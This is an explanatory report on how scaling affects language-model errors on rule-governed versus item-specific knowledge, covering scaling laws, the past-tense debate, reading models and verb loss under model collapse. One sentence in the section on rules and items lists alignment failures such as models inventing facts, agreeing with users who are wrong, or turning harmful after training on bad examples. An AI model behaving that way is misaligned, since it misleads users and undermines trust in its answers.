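# Which AI model errors disappear with scale and which persist: rule-governed and item-specific knowledge

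## Rules, exceptions and model size: the terms and the prediction

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. Some of what it has to learn follows rules, and some has to be stored item by item. An English speaker who knows that the past tense of "walk" is "walked" can form the past tense of a verb they have just learned. But "went" can't be worked out from "go" or any other verb, so it has to be stored. Similarly, someone who knows how to carry can add 37 and 48 without having seen that sum before, and someone who knows that verbs agree with their subjects can apply that rule in a new sentence. A plumber's phone number and the year a local museum opened have to be learned individually, because they can't be worked out from other phone numbers or opening dates.

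Regular knowledge follows from a pattern shared by many cases, so a learner can work out a new case. Idiosyncratic knowledge concerns a single item and must be stored, because the learner cannot work it out from other items. Some domains mix the two. English verbs, for example, are quasi-regular, meaning that the exceptions partly follow patterns of their own (sing–sang, ring–rang). Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks handle such domains as people do, and *How do we get there?* (Ma and Gao, 2022) takes up the question with current architectures.

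Two kinds of frequency matter for both sorts of knowledge. Token frequency is how often one item occurs, and it is very high for "went". Type frequency is how many different items follow a pattern, and for the ending -ed it is thousands of verbs. Most facts have a low token frequency and can't be inferred from a pattern. They make up the long tail, the many items that each occur rarely in the training data. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes rare entities, niche expertise and thinly documented history in this group.

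### How a language model learns

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

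This procedure doesn't label tokens as instances of a rule or as facts. The model predicts "walked", "went", the 85 after a sum and the year after a museum's name as next tokens, using the same parameters for all of them. An adjustment that helps with one can therefore undo what the model had learned about another. Researchers call this interference.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers to make it helpful, honest and safe. The goal changes from predicting the next token in existing text to producing answers that earn good ratings. A model may learn a fact in pretraining and still give a different answer after post-training.

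### Scale and the scaling law

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. The three are linked: the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their final loss with one formula:

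L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

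The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula fit their data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding in the published numbers. They refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a chart and obtained L₀ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The published B was 410.7, and the published constants called for about 70 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the new ones. With the corrected values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of about 2.53. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,900 times as much computation to train, should reach about 1.97. At these losses, the smaller model gives the actual next token a geometric mean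 probability of about 8% and the larger model about 14%, compared with about 16% for the ideal predictor.

The formula also implies that more text cannot always make up for fewer parameters. As D grows without limit, the last term vanishes, but the 1-billion-parameter model's loss still ends at about 2.17, well above the large model's 1.97. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the larger model must learn some part of the data that the smaller one would miss even with endless training. They present this as a motivation for experiments, not as a proof, since the power law may not hold at that extreme. Their caution seems right, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, when fitted to small runs, predicts the loss of large runs badly, and worse as the gap in computation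 widens.

### What the average hides

A fall from 2.53 to 1.97 could come from a slight improvement on every token, or from complete success on some tokens and none on the rest. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can't be used to identify which errors have disappeared.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve is the sum of many abrupt improvements. In this account, a model's knowledge consists of separate units, such as a fact or a procedure like addition. Each unit is either learned or not, and the model learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th unit in this order helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), then after a model has learned the first n units, the loss it can still remove is the sum of the shares beyond n, which is proportional to n^−α. If every unit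 takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and this remaining loss has the same form as the A/N^a term above.

Real models fit this picture only in part. Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the Pythia models, a public family that differs mainly in size. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, report a pattern closer to single jumps. In one of their experiments, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on the same number of tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a test set. The curves had much the same shape and differed mainly in the model size at which the drop came. The number of drops at each size was nearly enough to reconstruct the slope of the average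 loss. The fit picks out only the largest drop for each token, which may be why the improvement looks more abrupt than in Michaud and colleagues' results.

Lower average loss doesn't always bring better results on ordinary tests either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend. An average can also hide errors within a single skill. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied agreement errors such as "the keys to the cabinet is", where the verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject. Models usually write grammatically, and these errors are concentrated in particular contexts, so an overall grammar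 score hides them.

### Three comparisons

The claim that larger models no longer make a particular mistake can rest on quite different kinds of evidence. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models that differ only in size and were trained in the same way on the same text. The Pythia models allow this comparison because they were all trained on about 300 billion tokens of one corpus.

More often, people compare a new generation of models with an old one, and then the data, the length of training and the post-training have usually changed as well. These changes can hide the effect of size. Chinchilla, a model from Hoffmann and colleagues, had 70 billion parameters and the earlier Gopher had 280 billion. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation but beat Gopher across a wide range of tests because it had trained on more than four times as much text. Size and training data are just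 as hard to separate today. About 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheap to run.

The remaining comparison is between a model and the same model after further post-training. Size is constant, so any change in the model's errors comes from the new training signal. Errors can increase as well as decrease. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate model size, cites evidence that models lose facts over successive stages of post-training.

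Only comparisons between models trained with the same recipe isolate the effect of scale. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Predictable Confabulations*, where they asked models for scholarly references on topics of differing obscurity. Across 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within single families they explained 74% to 94%, although these figures are rough because each family had only three to six models. Researchers can seldom afford such strict comparisons at commercial sizes. The largest model in Huang and colleagues' controlled experiments, for example, has 4 billion parameters. Evidence about the biggest models therefore tends to come from comparing generations, which differ in more than size.

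### The prediction

Every case that follows a rule helps a model learn that rule. Suppose the past tenses of a thousand regular verbs each appear a hundred times in the training text. The model then sees 100,000 examples of the -ed pattern, but only a hundred of an irregular past tense that is as common as any one of the regular ones. If models learn the most useful things first, as Michaud and colleagues propose, they learn the pattern early and the exception late. A model also needs to store the pattern only once, whereas each exception and each fact takes up its own space.

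Claim 1: Errors on regular matter fall quickly as models grow, and can reach zero.

Claim 2: Errors on idiosyncratic matter fall slowly, and in order of frequency, so that the commonest items come right first.

Claim 3: Whatever the size of the model, some rare items are missing.

The claim about rule-governed knowledge needs a qualification, because some rules come up in the text more often than others. Huang and colleagues invented two small tasks, a comparison and a form of addition, on 100 arbitrary tokens, and mixed examples into ordinary training text at rates from about a thousand per batch down to one every ten batches. They kept half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing, so a model had to learn the structure, not memorise pairs, to score well. Larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks much better than small ones. In the small models, updates from the rest of the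 text erased what the model had learned from each rare example before the next one arrived. Learning a rule that the text seldom uses therefore takes a larger model, much as learning a rare fact does. But errors on the rule should disappear together, including on new cases, while errors on facts have to disappear one at a time. If larger models trained with the same recipe kept failing at a rule that the text uses often, that would be evidence against the claim.

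Smith and colleagues put the exponent relating rank to frequency at about 1.23 for scholarly concepts. As an illustration, if knowledge in general follows a similar curve and each item takes the same number of parameters, a model needs to be about six times larger to reach items ten times rarer. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports the ordering from common to rare. Rarer sequences tended to be learned later, and larger models followed the same curve out to rarer ones. However, the models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence later in training, and in the extreme case the largest one-layer models needed only one.

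That last result bears on the claim about missing items. The weak form of the claim is easy to defend, since a model of any size will lack a phone number that never appears in its training text. The strong form is that models also lack some items that did appear, because storage is limited (by one estimate, to about two bits of fact per parameter) and common items crowd out rare ones. The strong form would be false if very large models could reliably retain items that appeared only once in training.

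### Rule, item or something else

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its literature describes failures, such as models inventing facts, agreeing with users who are wrong, or turning harmful after training on a few bad examples. The prediction implies that the effect of scale on each failure depends on what the model has not learned. If it has not yet learned a common rule, a larger model should correct the failure in all cases. If it lacks an item, a larger model helps only when the item appears often enough in the training data, and it may be better to let the model look the fact up or train it to say that it doesn't know. But a model may have learned both the rule and the fact and still give the wrong answer, because training favoured a different answer or something in the prompt triggered one.

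A score alone does not show which kind of error a model is making. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nost pointed out that a model can get half of a maths test wrong because it lacks the technique for half of the questions, lapses at random, is confused by the phrasing of some questions, or keeps imitating a weak student after one slip. This observation is still valid, although the essay's forecast that larger models would bring no fundamentally new strengths has not held up well. Telling these causes apart requires checking which items fail and how often they occur in the training text, then rewording the questions to see whether the answers change.

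## English past tense: one mechanism or two

The longest-running argument about rules and exceptions in neural networks concerns the English past tense, and it starts from a mistake children make. Young children use only a few past-tense forms, mostly very common irregular ones such as "came", "got" and "went", and they usually get them right. Later, when they know many regular verbs, they start to say "comed" and "goed". They also add "-ed" to invented verbs. If told that a man is "ricking", they usually say that he "ricked" yesterday. Over the following years the correct irregular forms return. Psychologists call the errors overregularisation, and the fall and recovery in accuracy U-shaped learning. Since adults don't say "goed", linguists took the error as evidence that the child had worked out a rule.

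The U-shaped curve is shallow, however. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) examined about 11,500 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5%. Children did tend to use correct forms for a long time before their first error. But the errors never replaced the correct forms, and a child may use "went", "goed" and "wented" in the same conversation.

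### The 1986 network

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland presented a neural network that goes through a similar sequence without being given a rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the shape of the cells, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule isn't stored in the wax.

The network has a layer of input units for the sound of the verb's stem, a layer of output units for the sound of its past tense, and an adjustable connection from every input unit to every output unit. Both layers have a fixed size but words vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. About 35 distinct sounds give almost 43,000 triples, and giving each triple its own unit in both layers would have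 required about two billion connections. They therefore described each triple by features of its sounds, such as "liquid, unvoiced, end of word" for the last triple in "help". Verbs that end in similar sounds then share many input units, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights of its connections from the active input units. It switches on with probability

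p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. The training procedure then compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If the unit is right, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the weights from all active input units go up by one step and the threshold goes down by one. If it is on and should be off, the changes run the other way. The procedure is the same for "walk" and "go".

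Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy version of their model to show that learning a rule can temporarily disrupt a known exception. The network has eight input and eight output units. Every input switches on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception among the 18 possible inputs is 1-4-7, which stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After 10 passes, the network was applying the rule to the exception, which it had mostly got right before. It still got the exception wrong more than half of the time after 40 passes, but was nearly always correct after 500.

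The dip comes from how the weights change during training. Eight of the nine patterns that contain unit 7 follow the rule, so at first most corrections strengthen the connection from input 7 to output 8. This is interference in the sense of the previous section. But only errors lead to corrections, so once the regular patterns come out right, they stop changing the weights, and the exception accounts for more and more of the remaining corrections. These gradually build strong connections from units 1 and 4 to output 7, which together outweigh the rule.

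The full simulation did the same with real verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, which raised the share of regular verbs in the training set from 20% to 80%. The network began to regularise irregular verbs it had already learned, then slowly recovered.

### Stored words and a rule

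The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. One of their most damaging objections, as Kirov and Cotterell (2018) recount in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, was that the network regressed because the experimenters changed its training data. But the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and children's own early vocabulary does not lean towards irregular verbs.

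Pinker and Prince also argued that the network learned the past tense poorly. They estimated that it ranked the correct form first for only about 67% of verb stems, and many of its mistakes were unlike children's. It produced blends such as "ated", used "pang" as the past tense of "ping", and turned "mail" into "membled". Some of these problems came from representing words as sets of triples. The words *algal* and *algalgal* in the Australian language Oykangand have the same set, so the network can't tell them apart, while the similar-sounding words "slit" and "silt" have no triples in common.

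Pinker, with Prince and later the neuroscientist Michael Ullman, proposed a different account, the words-and-rules theory. It holds that people store irregular past tenses in memory like other words, and form regular ones with a rule that attaches -ed to any verb. The rule applies by default unless the speaker finds a stored past tense, which blocks it. A child says "goed" when the memory of "went" is too weak to come to mind. People also sometimes offer "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", by analogy with "flung" and "clung", so the theory treats memory as more than a list. Pinker and his colleagues accepted something like a network for the irregular verbs but denied that it could also account for the regular ones.

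McClelland and Patterson replied in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) that a single graded system fits the evidence better. If children discover a rule, they should start to use it suddenly, and Marcus and colleagues had reported that one child, Adam, went from marking no regular past tenses to marking all of them within three months. McClelland and Patterson pointed out that the 100% figure was based on eight observations, and that one could equally describe the same record as a rise from 24% to 44% over six months. The data are too sparse to be strong evidence for either side.

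Their evidence on adults is better. A rule that depends only on whether a word is a verb should apply equally well to all verbs. But people give higher ratings to regular past tenses of invented verbs that end like "rush" or "laugh", as more than 300 real verbs do, all of them regular. Meaning also affects which past tense people choose. When the context suggested that the invented verb "frink" meant something like drinking, people typically chose "frank", and when it suggested something like blinking, they shifted towards "frinked".

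Evidence from brain damage had seemed to favour two mechanisms. One patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones, as if the patient had lost the rule but still remembered the irregular forms. However, regular past tenses tend to end in longer clusters of consonants, which are harder to say. McClelland and Patterson, with other researchers, tested ten patients who had shown the same pattern. On an ordinary list of verbs, the patients scored 37% on irregulars and 20% on regulars. When the regular and irregular verbs were equally hard to pronounce, the scores were 26% on irregulars and 29% on regulars. This removes one of the strongest arguments for a separate rule, but it does not show that no such rule exists. McClelland and Patterson conceded that a theory whose rules are graded and sensitive to sound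 and meaning might be impossible to distinguish from their own.

McClelland and Patterson also argue in their reply that most irregular verbs partly follow the regular pattern. By their count, 177 of 181 English exceptions do, and the only ones that do not are "be", "go" and the derivatives of "go". Of the 181, 59% have past tenses that end in d or t, as regular ones do. "Kept" has the regular ending and differs from "keeped" only in its vowel, a change it shares with "slept" and "wept". Nearly all the others, such as "sang" and "rose", keep the consonants of the stem. A network can produce "kept" using most of the connections that produce "helped", whereas under the words-and-rules theory, memory has to store "kept" whole. If the network account is right, a model needs much less item-specific knowledge for "kept" than for "went".

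### How many exceptions a rule can have

The linguist Charles Yang proposed a threshold, the tolerance principle, for the number of exceptions beyond which learners stop extending a rule to new words. Suppose that a speaker keeps the exceptions in a list, ordered by frequency, and has to go through all of them before applying the rule. With e exceptions, every regular verb then costs e steps. The alternative is to do without a rule and keep all N verbs in one list, again with the commonest first. If the second verb is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, finding a verb in this list takes about N/ln N steps on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule saves time, and is therefore productive, as long as

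e ≤ N / ln N

For N = 1,000, ln N is about 6.91, so the rule can have up to about 145 exceptions. McClelland and Patterson cite a figure of 86% for the share of the 1,000 most common English verbs that are regular, which leaves about 140 exceptions, just under the limit. But Rumelhart and McClelland's example of a young child's past tenses has only seven verbs: "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went". The limit for seven verbs is 3.6 and five of these are irregular, so the child should not yet have a productive rule. The principle therefore predicts that overregularisation starts once the vocabulary has grown enough, without any sudden change in what the child hears.

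The same limit does not seem to apply to networks. Kirov and Cotterell put the 1986 set at 506 verbs with 98 irregulars, more than the 81 or so that the principle allows, yet the network still regularised. The principle counts each verb once, however common it is. Whether this also holds for language models matters later in this report.

### The same test with modern networks

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the experiment with a type of network common in machine translation at the time. It processes and produces one sound at a time, so it doesn't need the triples. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held out a tenth for testing. The network saw every training verb once per pass, so there was no jump in the input. It learned nearly all the training verbs, including 97.6% of the irregulars. On verbs it had never seen, it got 98.9% of the regulars and 28.6% of the irregulars right.

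The low score on new irregulars is expected, because the sound of an unfamiliar verb doesn't determine whether it is irregular. The network got those verbs wrong by regularising them, as in "throwed", and it made no blends like "ated". The ones it got right were usually similar to verbs in its training data. "Retold", "partook" and "withdrew" are prefixed forms of familiar irregulars, and "slung" resembles "flung". A rule-learning program that Kirov and Cotterell ran for comparison scored 100% on new regular verbs but regularised every irregular verb, even those in its training data.

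These results show that networks can learn the past tense, but they are weaker evidence that networks learn it as children do. Kirov and Cotterell found no clear overall U-shaped curve in accuracy when the training input stayed constant. The network instead wavered on individual verbs, producing "clinged", then "clung", then "clinged" again before settling. Pinker and Prince were therefore probably right that the sudden increase in input caused the large dip in the 1986 model's accuracy.

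Later studies gave reason to doubt the resemblance to people. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, such networks correlated only weakly with human judgements of invented English verbs, at 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The other used invented German nouns. German has several plural endings, none of which covers most nouns, but the network put -e on about 80% of the invented nouns, compared with 45% for German speakers. It had learned to extend the most common ending, which in English happens to be the regular one.

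Ma and Gao trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on nearly the same verbs. Accuracy was at least 93% on new regular verbs and between 0% and 22% on new irregular verbs. They also trained versions that first label the verb as regular or irregular and then produce the past tense. In the versions trained on data where common verbs appear more often, supplying the correct label raised accuracy on new irregular verbs from 3–12% to 30–57%. So the models had often learned how that kind of irregular verb changes but lacked the information that the particular verb was irregular, which a learner can't work out.

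Stored exceptions can lead a model to inflect similar-sounding regular verbs as if they were irregular. More than half of the few mistakes on regular verbs in Ma and Gao's main experiments were irregular forms, such as "foun" for "fined", and Kirov and Cotterell's network produced "thun" for "thinned".

### Rules or analogies in language models

For English verbs, a rule and an analogy with known verbs usually give the same answer, because most known verbs are regular. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, looked for a case where the two give different answers. Adding -ity or -ness turns an English adjective into a noun. Adjectives in -able take -ity far more often than -ness ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either.

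Hofmann and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, an open model whose training text is public. They fitted two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in that text. One extracts rules and weights them by reliability. The other stores the words and chooses by similarity to them. Each had one version that counts every word once and another that counts every occurrence. The researchers then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, checked that none appeared in the text, and compared the simple models' choices with GPT-J's.

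All the simple models made identical predictions for adjectives ending in -able and -ish, so these endings can't separate the theories. For -ous, the analogy model that counts occurrences agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the better rule model 65.7%, a statistically significant difference. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, and the difference was not significant. For example, the rule model chose -ity for the invented adjective "pepulative" because most adjectives with similar endings take -ity. GPT-J chose -ness, in line with the training text's counts for a similar word, where "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy account has only a modest advantage here, since about 30% of GPT-J's choices on these two endings still differ from its predictions.

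Hofmann and colleagues also measured how strongly GPT-J prefers a noun that occurs in its training text over the alternative that doesn't. If the model only applied a rule, the noun's frequency should make no difference. The preference was stronger for frequent nouns with all ten endings tested, even very regular ones such as -ish and -less, where the effect was smallest. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. But the evidence shows only that it stores regular forms. The words-and-rules theory also allows people to store regular forms, and a system with both a rule and stored copies could show the same effect.

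When 22 native speakers chose between the two nouns, the analogy model that counts each word once matched their choices best, with 76% agreement for adjectives ending in -ive and 64% for those ending in -ous. Agreement was 63% and 50% for GPT-J, and 44% and 40% for GPT-4, which is newer and larger. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that both language models give too much weight to how often individual words occur, and GPT-4 if anything more so. This is weak evidence about scale, since the two models differ in much more than size. An invented adjective also has no correct noun, so disagreeing with people is not an error in the usual sense. Still, the result does not support the idea that larger models generalise more like people.

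Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues tested whether networks extend an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs. In verbs like *salir*, "to leave", the irregular stem of *salgo* ("I leave") appears throughout the present subjunctive, as in *salga*, while other present forms have *sal-*. About 7% of Spanish verbs do this. In an earlier study, 107 Spanish speakers received two forms of an invented verb with such a change and had to supply another. They used the irregular stem in 33% of their answers. Transformers trained on Spanish verbs chose it in 49% of cases when 10% of the training verbs were irregular, which is close to the share in real Spanish, and in 43% to 44% when the share was 50% or 90%.

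People clearly preferred regular forms, using about 1.9 for every irregular one, whereas the models with realistic training data had almost no preference. The models were also more likely to use the irregular stem when the invented verb resembled a real irregular verb, an effect absent from the human data. Some of the gap may come from the method. The people saw whole sentences and the models did not, and when an Italian study let people choose between two given forms, about 60% chose the irregular one.

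Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, blame inconsistent training and testing for much of the confusion about whether networks learn as people do. Looking back on the original debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. The debate did settle that one network can learn thousands of regular verbs and nearly all the exceptions it has seen, without a separate store for either. Whether such a network has a rule in Pinker's sense remains open. A likely complication for the prediction about scale is that errors on a rule may not all disappear together. They should last longest in words that closely resemble learned exceptions, such as "thin", which resembles "win" and "spin".

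## How frequency protects exceptions

Reading aloud is a good test of how frequency and regularity interact, because researchers can time it. English spelling is quasi-regular, like the past tense. Most words that end in -int rhyme with "mint", but "pint" doesn't. In the 1980s, the psychologist Mark Seidenberg and others measured how quickly skilled readers start to say a printed word. Exceptions slowed readers down mainly when the words were rare. Readers took little or no extra time to start saying a common exception such as "have", and frequency made little difference to how quickly they read regular words.

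Regularity is also a matter of degree. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1979 experiment which found that people hesitate slightly even over regular words if a similar word breaks the pattern, as "both" does for "moth". Later experiments did not always find this. To explain the mixed results, Seidenberg and two colleagues proposed in 1990 that the effect depends on the total frequency of a word's friends, which are spelled and pronounced like it, and of its enemies, which are spelled like it but pronounced differently. "Mint" has many friends and one rather rare enemy, "pint", which barely affects it. "Gown" has friends in "down" and "town" but enemies in "shown" and "grown", so people should hesitate over it more.

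### The formula

Plaut and colleagues derived this pattern from a very simple network. It has input units for the spelling and output units for the pronunciation, and training strengthens a connection whenever the units at its two ends agree. Suppose that one output unit should be +1 for the vowel in "pint" and −1 for the vowel in "mint". After training, its response to a test word t is

s(t) = σ( ε × Σ F(p) × s(p) × O(p,t) )

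The sum runs over all the training words p. F(p) is how often word p occurred in training, s(p) is its correct output (+1 or −1), O(p,t) is how much its spelling overlaps with that of the test word, and ε is the learning rate. The squashing function σ(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1 keeps the response between −1 and +1 and flattens out towards both ends. If a word's overlap with itself is 1, and we count a response as positive when it favours the correct vowel, the formula becomes

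response = σ( ε × [own frequency + support from friends − opposition from enemies] )

where each friend or enemy counts in proportion to its frequency and its overlap.

For an illustration, Plaut and colleagues gave the test word ten neighbours, each with a frequency of 1 and an overlap of 0.75, as if the words shared three letters out of four. They set ε to 0.2. An exception has one friend and nine enemies, so its neighbours contribute 0.75 − 6.75 = −6. If the exception itself has a frequency of 1, the response is σ(0.2 × (1 − 6)) = σ(−1) = −0.46, and the network produces the wrong vowel. If it has a frequency of 20, the response is σ(0.2 × (20 − 6)) = σ(2.8) = 0.89, which is close to the correct value of 1. The same calculation for other kinds of word gives these responses:

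| Kind of word | Friends | Enemies | Response at frequency 1 | Response at frequency 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 1 | 9 | −0.46 | 0.89 |
| Ambiguous, like "gown" | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Regular with some enemies | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Fully regular | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Being twenty times as common raises the response by 1.35 for the exception but only 0.30 for the fully regular word. The regular word's friends already provide most of the input required, and the squashing function leaves little room for improvement. In this example, an exception has to be more than six times as common as each of its neighbours before the network gets it right. The rare regular word gets a weaker response (0.69) than the common exception (0.89).

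### What correcting errors changes

The simple network keeps strengthening connections even for words it already gets right. Networks that learn only from their errors, as language models and the 1986 past-tense network do, handle exceptions better. Plaut and colleagues compared the two ways of learning on ten equally common words: "pint", five words that rhyme with "mint", and four in -ine such as "pine". The simple learning rule gave "pint" a response of −0.46, because its neighbours' combined influence outweighed its own. With error correction, the response was 0.41 after 20 passes. As in Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network, the exception gained influence because the network kept getting it wrong. The changes went mainly to the letter that sets "pint" apart, P, whose weight was 2.37, compared with 1.00 under the simple rule.

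For the same reason, the advantage of common words should shrink as training goes on. A model can therefore learn a rare exception in its training data if it trains long enough and has enough units to represent it.

Plaut and colleagues confirmed this with a larger network, which had a layer of hidden units between spelling and sound and learned about 3,000 one-syllable words. They weighted each word by its real frequency, which ranges from about 70,000 per million for "the" to 1 per million or less. After 1,300 passes the network mispronounced seven words, all very rare and with unusual spellings for their sounds: "bas", "beau", "cache", "cyst", "gent", "tsar" and "yeah". An earlier version, trained with the range of frequencies compressed to about 16 to 1, had learned every word after 300 passes. But it had more trouble with common exceptions than with common regular words, a difference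 people typically don't show. With real frequencies, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

Rare exceptions also tend to be vulnerable to damage. When researchers removed units or connections from a predecessor of this network, it became especially likely to read these words as if they were regular. Patients with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, make similar errors, such as reading "sew" as "sue".

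### Irregular verbs over the centuries

If learners tend to lose rare exceptions, a language should lose them too, as each generation learns from the one before. Lieberman, Michel and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Evolutionary Dynamics of Language* (2007) by following 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English. Of these, 145 were still irregular in Middle English and 98 are today. The time it took for half the verbs of a given frequency to become regular was proportional to the square root of that frequency, so a verb used 100 times less often became regular 10 times as fast.

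Over shorter periods the trend is harder to see. *English verb regularization in books and tweets* describes verbs that are still changing, such as "burnt", which is giving way to "burned", but calls the Google Books word counts often used to track such changes highly problematic. According to *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, the number of irregular verbs in American English stayed largely constant over 160 years. The share of verbs that are regular grew, mainly because new verbs, which are nearly always regular, entered the language. Throughout the period, 65% to 70% of past-tense forms in running text were irregular, because the most common verbs are irregular.

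In *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology*, Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018) tested whether frequency itself protects irregular verbs. Historical records can't settle this, because common verbs also differ from rare ones in other ways, so the researchers changed the frequencies directly. They trained a neural network on English verb forms, used its output to train a second network, and used the second network's output to train a third. They stopped training each network early so that it could not memorise everything. When verbs appeared as often as they do in real text, the first network reproduced 97% of the irregular forms. When all forms were equally common, it reproduced 39%, with errors such as "buyed", "bringed" and "thinked", while regular forms were hardly affected. Most of the loss occurred in this first network, and the third still produced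 34% of the irregular forms.

The tolerance principle from the previous section counts each verb once, however common it is. In this experiment, both conditions had the same verbs and the same number of exceptions, yet one network kept nearly all the irregular forms and the other lost most of them. The number of exceptions is therefore not enough to predict whether networks like these will keep them.

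Common exceptions can also help preserve rare ones. "Underwent" is rare, but it follows the pattern of "went". Cotterell and colleagues tested this by keeping the frequencies of some verb forms and shuffling those of the rest. Somewhat fewer of the unshuffled irregular forms survived than with natural frequencies, with 94% remaining after three generations. This suggests that related forms had helped preserve them, although the researchers tried only one shuffle, and another might have given a different result.

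### Models trained on model output

Training language models on text that other models wrote can cause model collapse, in which rare words and constructions disappear and the text becomes more uniform. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines what happens to irregular verbs. The researchers started with 50,000 passages from a public text collection and two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. They repeated this ten times and measured the share of regular forms among 200 English verbs, half of them irregular.

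Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" survived to the tenth, although the text from that generation also included "goed", and "beed" as a past form of "be". By then, irregular forms had declined by 42.7% in the LLaMA-2 experiment. The size of the loss is unclear, however, because Guo and colleagues also report that the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, which would mean that the irregular share fell by about two thirds. Among the sentence patterns they tracked, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

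The original models' training data surely included "wrung" many times, and every generation started from an original model. The errors therefore came from the text used for further training, and a few thousand steps on that text could override what the model had already learned. Sampling made this worse because the settings favoured likely words, so a form that was already rare became rarer in the next training set. When the researchers made the settings favour likely words even more strongly, the final share of regular forms rose to 92%.

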